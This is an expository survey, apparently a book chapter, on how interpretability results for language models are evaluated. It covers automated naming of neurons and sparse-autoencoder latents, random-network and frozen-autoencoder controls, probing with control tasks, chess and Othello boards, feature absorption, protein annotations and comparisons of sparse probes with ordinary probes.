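Bills and colleagues scored names by simulation. GPT-4 received a neuron's proposed name and some text, without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the prediction misses the activation of 2 on the last token.

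According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, more than 1,000 names scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also notes that a name describes only the text on which a neuron is active. A neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the same name would fit in either case.

Simulation is expensive because the language model predicts a number for every token. Later researchers mostly use *detection*, in which a language model reads the name and a set of texts and decides which texts activate the latent. In a variant called *fuzzing*, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that naming 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its methods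 and Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Korznikov and colleagues used detection to score their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. They chose 200 latents at random from each autoencoder and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, name each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the name to classify 100 passages, 50 that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The score is the share it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

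A test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples can give a high score to a name that is far too broad. In the earlier example of a million tokens, the latent was active on 950 French tokens and 50 others, and inactive on 9,050 French tokens. Suppose we test the name "French" on 50 tokens that activate this latent and 50 random tokens that do not. On average, 47.5 of the active tokens are French, and fewer than one of the inactive tokens is. The name therefore scores about 97%, although the latent is inactive on nine in ten French tokens. The name "French recipes", which describes the latent much better, also scores 97%. To separate the two names, the test would have to include French text that is not about cooking, and a random sample contains very little of it.

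### One neuron with several meanings

Names also depend on where the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT's final layer to turn each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two selections from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

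On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia selections, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. Its top sentences from the novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who used only one source would have named the neuron confidently, and the other sources would have contradicted that name.

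To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether they were reading top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

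The samples were small, with 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but the difference between 80% and 14% is too large to be due to chance. So the patterns were real properties of the sentences. But people found them just as often for directions that nobody had reason to think BERT used, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the arrangement of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and alike. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each source. A few unusual sentences added to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions most distant from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. The annotators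 contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

Some directions did have a consistent relation to the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four sources, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four. They recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets.

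Names for BERT's neurons are easy to fault because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were meant to solve that problem, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports similar trouble with their latents. The study used public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B to repeat work by Anthropic, an AI company that had named latents in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and used them to change the model's output. It reproduced the basic results, but found latents that were active in unexpected places and latents on similar themes that were hard to tell apart.

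An autoencoder's training doesn't prevent two latents from having nearly the same meaning, so both can have sensible names that don't show how they differ. A name can also be incomplete. If a latent responds to both "coffee" and "coffins", which share little apart from their first four letters, someone who reads a name based only on passages about coffee won't learn about the coffins. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that some unrelated meanings might be hidden in a latent's weaker activations, which a list of top examples leaves out.

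### Errors of inclusion and omission

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-4 names that had scored best, with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They looked for errors of inclusion, where the name covers something that does not activate the neuron, and errors of omission, where it leaves out something that does. One neuron named "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the test sentences, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

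To find errors of inclusion, the team had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each name and put them into sentences. To find errors of omission, they searched a large body of text for examples that activated the neuron and checked whether the name covered them. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that its name covered, and the name covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall because they judge the name as a predictor of the neuron. The two terms are swapped in the French example, which judged the latent as a detector of French.

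The two figures combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 ÷ (0.64 + 0.50) = 0.56

When Huang and colleagues paired names with neurons at random, the F1 score was 0.00. The names were therefore informative, but much less accurate than you would expect from a correlation of 0.8.

The simulation score could miss these errors because it used only ten excerpts for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on "2000" but is named "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The name could therefore well get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

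More than 30% of the names in the full set also contained the phrase "related to", which makes errors hard to define. Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Someone who wants the name to pass can choose whichever reading fits.

They also tested whether the named neurons affected the model's answers. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If certain neurons carry the location, giving them the values they have for another country should change the answer to that country's capital. The researchers chose neurons whose names mentioned locations, numbers, verbs or times, starting with the highest-scoring names. Replacing these neurons' values worked about as well as replacing those of randomly chosen neurons, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons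 by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either method.

The last result suggests that the problem was the names, because the network had neurons that mattered for these tasks but the names did not identify them. A 2023 language model wrote the names, and current models would probably write better ones. But a better model would not fix a test with five random excerpts, and it might produce more names that are plausible but slightly wrong.

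### Transformers with random weights

Errors in individual names matter less if the average score still shows whether an autoencoder has found something the network learned. One way to test this is to apply the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did so with the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

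- the ordinary trained model
- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the weights in that part of the model
- the same, except that the model kept its trained word embeddings
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it appeared.

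The last version serves as a lower limit, since its input no longer contains any consistent information about the text. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B named 100 randomly chosen latents, and Heap and colleagues scored the names mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored worse than the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, in which the scores clearly separated trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer.

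A random network can produce latents with good names because it does not destroy its input. Each word still has its own vector, and the residual stream carries this vector forward as later layers add to it. Random weights also preserve sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few features, x = Az, then multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

Wx = (WA)z.

The result is a sum with the same values z and new directions, the columns of WA, which an autoencoder may be able to find. The ReLU complicates this, but in Heap and colleagues' experiments with small random networks, the outputs were often even easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. They do not determine which of these effects explains the results for transformers.

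The examples show that the random networks preserve information about individual tokens. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent was most active on the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people who train others, and another on "papers". In a version with random weights, the top passages for one latent all contained the token "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The language model named this latent as individuals who possess or have authority over something, so it can misname even a latent that responds to a single token.

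Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a latent's total activation that fall on each distinct token in its top examples, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The latents with good names in the random networks also tended to have low entropy, whereas the trained network had some latents with both a good name and high entropy. We would expect this difference if training had produced features more abstract than single words, but the average naming score does not show it.

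The autoencoder latents from the random networks seem to have tracked real properties of the input, since the activations contained information about which word was present. The "trainers" latent, for example, tracked that word. But the network had not learned to represent it, so a good name, even one with a high score, cannot by itself show that a latent is a learned feature.

The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. They suggest that text is a special case because individual words are rare and already meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

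### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. If the usual scores show that an autoencoder has learned the network's features, an autoencoder that could not learn properly should do much worse. They built three such baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, each latent's direction is random and stays fixed. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, trains normally.
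- In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and fixed. Training can change only how strong the response must be for the latent to become active, and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. The encoder trains normally.

In their summary, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The probing test uses a single latent to classify texts by properties such as language or topic, and the editing test measures whether swapping latents changes one fact in the model's answers without changing others. The full results for one design, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma-2-2B show where the last two pairs of figures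 come from:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The summary takes the best baseline on each test, but no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on all of them. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on probing but fell well behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each test, across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three random seeds for each autoencoder. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on causal editing.

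The gaps are still much smaller than most people would expect. On probing, a score of 0.72 is only 0.03 above the frozen decoder, though it is 0.22 above guessing, which scores 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Some of the close results reflect a weak test more than the quality of the autoencoders. On Llama 3 8B, one autoencoder with a frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score of exactly 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder of the same design, so the causal editing test cannot support strong claims about either one.

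### How much a frozen autoencoder can learn

These autoencoders are only partly random, because both versions of the frozen decoder leave the encoder free to learn. This matters most for interpretability, since a latent's name and score depend only on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, but this does not show that random latents are interpretable, because its encoder may have learned to detect real features and attached them to poor directions.

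The frozen encoder is the fairer control for naming, because training cannot change what its latents respond to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas at least two thirds of the fully trained autoencoder's latents must have done so to average 0.90. On this comparison, training makes a large difference. Many random latents still have good names, perhaps for the same reason that Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for most random directions in BERT. In a trained network, passages that lie far along a random direction can resemble one another.

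The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction d that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u can be any direction at right angles to r. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose u to point almost exactly at a feature, which gives d a similarity of about 0.6 to it.

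Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that at least one of the 73,728 latents could point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature still carries a good deal of information about it, even though a large part of the latent remains random.

They also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned part of a direction can have a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence for their argument than the result at 0.8, because the scores stayed fairly high even though the maximum length of the learned part was halved, although the limits still did not apply to the encoder.

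For the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution that matched the spread of real activations. When they drew directions evenly from all possibilities instead, explained variance was 0.43 rather than 0.57. So even the fixed directions in the table contained some information about the network, which gave the frozen decoder an advantage.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may reconstruct activations well by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering the network's own. They call this lazy training, and designed the soft-frozen decoder to test it. In one run, the explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with about 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to their random starting points. They do not claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

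Studies that compare seeds give a reason to doubt that lazy training explains every latent. Suppose two soft-frozen autoencoders start from different random directions, and each has a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the same feature. The random parts of the two latents are unrelated, so the similarity between the latents is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents in their Llama autoencoders matched across seeds with a similarity of at least 0.7. Those latents must have moved much further from their starting points than a soft-frozen decoder allows. Lazy training could still describe many of the other 70%.

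### Weak tests and real features

A score that fails to separate trained autoencoders from partly random ones does not show that the trained latents are false. Similarly, if unprepared students average 87 on an exam and prepared students average 90, the exam is a poor test of preparation, but the prepared students may still know the subject. Both teams accept this limit on their results. Heap and colleagues expect trained transformers to contain features that random ones lack, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

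The control results make a good score weaker evidence that a latent stands for a learned feature. Suppose that 90% of latents that stand for learned features pass a naming test, and that 80% of other latents also pass. If we initially thought a latent had an even chance of standing for a learned feature, a pass raises the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If only 30% of the others passed, it would rise to 75%. The test's value depends as much on the choice of control as on the score, so it matters whether the encoder or the decoder was frozen.

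Random variation in the scoring is a smaller problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random choices. The interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise. If scores for Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders vary as little, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, although they ran this test only once.

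A repeatable score can still be unhelpful for choosing between autoencoders. Chanin trained four versions of one design, each with three seeds, and found that the interpretability score did not reliably distinguish the versions. He checked some other scores against artificial data with known features, but he could not do this for the interpretability score because a language model needs real text to name a feature.

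Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new autoencoder train all three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap on each test separately. For naming, the frozen encoder should matter most. The inactive examples should also include near misses, such as French text that isn't about food, and the examples should come from more than one source. A name that passed these tests would be a much better description of when the latent is active, but it still wouldn't describe how the network uses the latent.

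## Comparing features with properties that can be measured separately

We can determine some properties of an input without looking at the network. The moves of a chess game determine where every piece stands, anyone can see the first letter of a word, and biologists have recorded which parts of many proteins bind zinc. These cases are the most like the fish sorter, because we can measure the property separately and then check whether anything in the network matches it.

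### Probes and control tasks

The usual tool for answering that question is a probe. Researchers run labelled examples through the network, record the activation x for each one, and look for weights w and a constant b such that

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Here w·x is the dot product of the two lists. This is a linear probe, and statisticians call the method logistic regression. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4, the activation (3, 4) gives 5 − 4 = 1, so p is 0.73. The activation (1, 2) gives −1.8, so p is 0.14. Since w is a direction, a linear probe that works well has found a direction that predicts the property.

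A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. It may find information that the network never uses. For example, a probe could identify words from the activations of a transformer with random weights, although the network has learned nothing. A probe can also learn the task itself from its training labels, not from the network. If the activation identifies the word, a probe for parts of speech can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "the" is an article.

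Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag every time the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

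selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

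Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because they can identify words more easily there.

If so, accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection. Its own method looked the least selective of those it compared on the control task, although its other results indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same control tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic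 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly the labels can be described to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as the final accuracy.

Control tasks remain in use because researchers can adapt them to a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUC than the control, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random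 negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe).

### Chess and Othello

The same comparison can be made for latents from a sparse autoencoder, although these are trained without the labels. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tried this on two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without tracking the pieces.

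A program can replay the moves to work out the exact position, so the right answers are known. Karvonen and colleagues turned each position into yes-or-no properties, such as whether a white knight is on f3. With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, chess has 768 of these properties. Othello has 128, because its discs come in only two colours. The team trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways.

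*Coverage* measures whether single latents match single properties. A latent counts as "on" when its value exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and the researchers try fractions from 0 to 0.9. For each property, they find the latent with the highest F1 score. They then average over all n properties:

coverage = (best F1 for property 1 + … + best F1 for property n) ÷ n

*Board reconstruction* measures whether the latents describe the position together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list, for each property, every latent that indicates it with a precision of at least 95%. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any latent on its list is on. They compare the predicted board with the real one and average the F1 scores over all positions. The best results were:

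| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Random networks do far worse here than on the naming tests. A list of moves does not show the position directly, so a network that only passes its input forward provides little information about it. The random network's coverage of 0.27 may still mean very little. A latent that is always on has perfect recall and precision equal to the property's frequency π, so its F1 score is 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.28 for a property present in 16% of positions.

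The gap between coverage and reconstruction in the trained networks suggests that many latents stand for something narrower than a piece on a square. Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 1,000 positions, and ten latents are each on in a separate 90 of those positions and in no others. The best single latent has a precision of 100% but a recall of 9%, for an F1 score of 0.17. Together, the ten latents have a recall of 90% and an F1 score of 0.95. This autoencoder preserves the information about the knight but has no single latent for "knight on f3".

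These scores also depend on how researchers define the properties. The latents usually tracked the board from the point of view of the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's turn, when the two descriptions agree. If they had labelled every position by colour, the same latents would have scored much lower.

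Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual scores (sparsity and the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions), but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

### First letters and absorption

Spelling allows a similar test in an ordinary language model. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. None of the autoencoders matched the probes' accuracy.

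One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent specific to the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from it.

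Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. The latent for "short" has absorbed part of the broader feature, and the latent for S has an exception that isn't reflected in its name. This happens because, as with the red cubes, one latent that combines the directions for "starts with S" and "short" has a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents and reconstructs the activation just as well. The combined direction works because "short" always begins with S. It would be wrong whenever the narrower feature occurred without the broader one.

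The researchers reproduced the effect on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower feature was present.

To measure absorption in real models, they first found the latents that together best identify each letter. They then looked for words on which all of those latents were inactive, although the probe recognised the letter. Such a word counts as absorbed if another latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer when the researchers set it to zero, and if that latent's direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's. The result is

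absorption rate = number of absorbed words ÷ number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The measured rate is probably too low because it excludes words where several latents share the missing part or where the main latent is only weakly active.

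Allowing more active latents did not solve the problem. Latents in sparser autoencoders tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in less sparse ones tended to have low precision and high recall. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg later found that the broad latent for words beginning with "a" returned in large dictionaries, which is more encouraging, but their result comes from embedding models. Another possible remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the first latents have to reconstruct activations without the later, narrower ones.

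Someone who read only the passages that most activate the S latent would have no reason to suspect that it fails to activate on "short". Comparing the latent with the probe and the word's spelling reveals the gap. We have no equally simple check for a latent that seems to detect deception, and Chanin and colleagues warn that such a latent could have similar exceptions.

### Protein annotations

Biology has much larger collections of labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids in a chain much as other language models predict words. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain, records facts about proteins, such as which positions bind a metal. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 10,000 latents on each layer of a small version of Meta's protein model ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons each.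 They then compared the latents with 433 types of Swiss-Prot annotation.

Simon and Zou counted a latent as a match if its F1 score for some annotation exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layers, up to 2,548 latents matched, covering up to 143 types of annotation. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched, covering 15 types. Part of this difference arises because there were more latents than neurons, since 2,548 out of 10,000 latents is about 25% and 46 out of 320 neurons is 14%. Their control is more persuasive than this comparison. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no latents matched the biological annotations, although hundreds tracked individual amino acids. Text networks with random weights similarly had latents for individual words.

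The number of matches depends on how recall is calculated. One latent is active at two positions in each of the test set's 45 tyrosine recombinase domains (a domain is a section of a protein with its own structure or function) and nowhere else. Each domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the latent's recall is only 0.011 and its F1 score is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain instead of by amino acid, which raises both figures to 1. This is reasonable when a label is coarser than the latent, but a latent can then score highly even if it is active in only a small part of each domain.

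A feature can also match an annotation well when another description fits it better. Three latents matched the annotation for the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the latent with the highest score was specific to that family. The other two responded to barrels of this kind in many proteins, including these receptors.

Later studies use larger models and more labels. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) applies an autoencoder with 16,384 latents to a protein model with 6 billion weights. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) uses annotations from more than 20 sources. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, compares latents with 562 annotations of individual positions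 and 8,714 of whole proteins. About one latent in a hundred was specific to a kind of position. In the examples given, F1 scores ranged from 0.96, for amino acids that bind the molecule ubiquinone, to 0.64, for those that hold iron-sulphur clusters.

Swiss-Prot is a less reliable reference than a chessboard because nobody has annotated every property of every protein. If a latent is active where the database has no annotation, the scoring counts a mistake, but the protein may still have the property. *RumiFold* therefore treats its scores as lower bounds, and Simon and Zou use such cases to suggest missing annotations.

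Laboratory experiments can provide a further check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) matched latents to annotations and then examined mutations that replace one amino acid with another. The more positions at which a mutation made a latent less active than in the normal protein, the more function the protein lost in laboratory tests. The matching used no data from those tests, so this is better evidence than another comparison with the annotation database.

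### Latents against simple probes

If latents correspond to properties that a network represents, a few of them should make a good probe. Such a *sparse probe* would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data, so it might do especially well when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

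For each dataset, the researchers selected the latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a sparse probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the activations directly. Picking the best autoencoder after seeing the test results would have been unfair, so they selected the method with the best AUC on validation data and then measured its AUC on the test data. They checked whether adding sparse probes to the five standard methods improved the result.

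With plenty of balanced data, letting the procedure choose sparse probes slightly lowered average performance on Gemma-2-9B. It chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets. Sparse probes also gave no average improvement when the researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples or made one answer much rarer than the other. When they flipped some of the training labels at random, the sparse probe did no better than logistic regression. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, the sparse probes often did worse.

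One of those failures shows how a latent can match a label in one setting but not in another. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a language model had named one latent "mentions of living rooms". That latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, so a test on English text would have confirmed its name, but its AUC on French sentences was only 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was inactive on the French one.

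Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues found one way such a result could arise. In their main comparison, which used only the last token of each text, sparse probes outperformed standard probes on 2.2% of datasets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the sparse probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the standard probes still had only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could also combine information from all the tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

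The latents did help find faults in the labels. One of them seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. About 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. This latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. However, logistic regression could also have led the researchers to the faulty labels.

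In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about a task more relevant to safety. They trained probes to recognise when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to cause harm. The test included new datasets, new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. A linear probe was almost perfect on this unfamiliar data, with an AUC of more than 0.999. No single latent fitted even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did fit it, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

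Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. On the unfamiliar data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also think "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect list of the model's features might not produce a good sparse probe. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but not to abandon it.

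The comparison slightly understated the usefulness of the latents, because the researchers had used them to clean the data. An early version of the training set had questions only among the harmless examples, and the researchers noticed this when a latent for question marks separated the harmless examples from the rest. They then removed such differences, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

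These results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders in place of probes when labels are available, but weaker evidence about whether latents are learned features. A linear probe uses the labels to choose its direction, and that direction may combine many features useful for the task. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a network's true features might give only a small advantage.

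More recent work has not reversed the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer autoencoder designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In his 2026 study of benchmarks, Chanin found that a test based on the 113 datasets was the most reliable of the six he examined, but it still did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. When the probes used 16 latents, a different version of the same design ranked first for each of three training seeds.

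### Tracking a property and using it

Outside labels can show whether a latent tracks a chosen property, at least for the kind of data tested, but they do not show that the network uses that property in its computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied a model that generates antibodies. Probes on the latents identified which region of the antibody an amino acid belonged to with 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for probes on the model's neurons. But when the researchers added a latent's direction to the activations to make the model produce a particular property, a close match between the latent and the property did not guarantee success.

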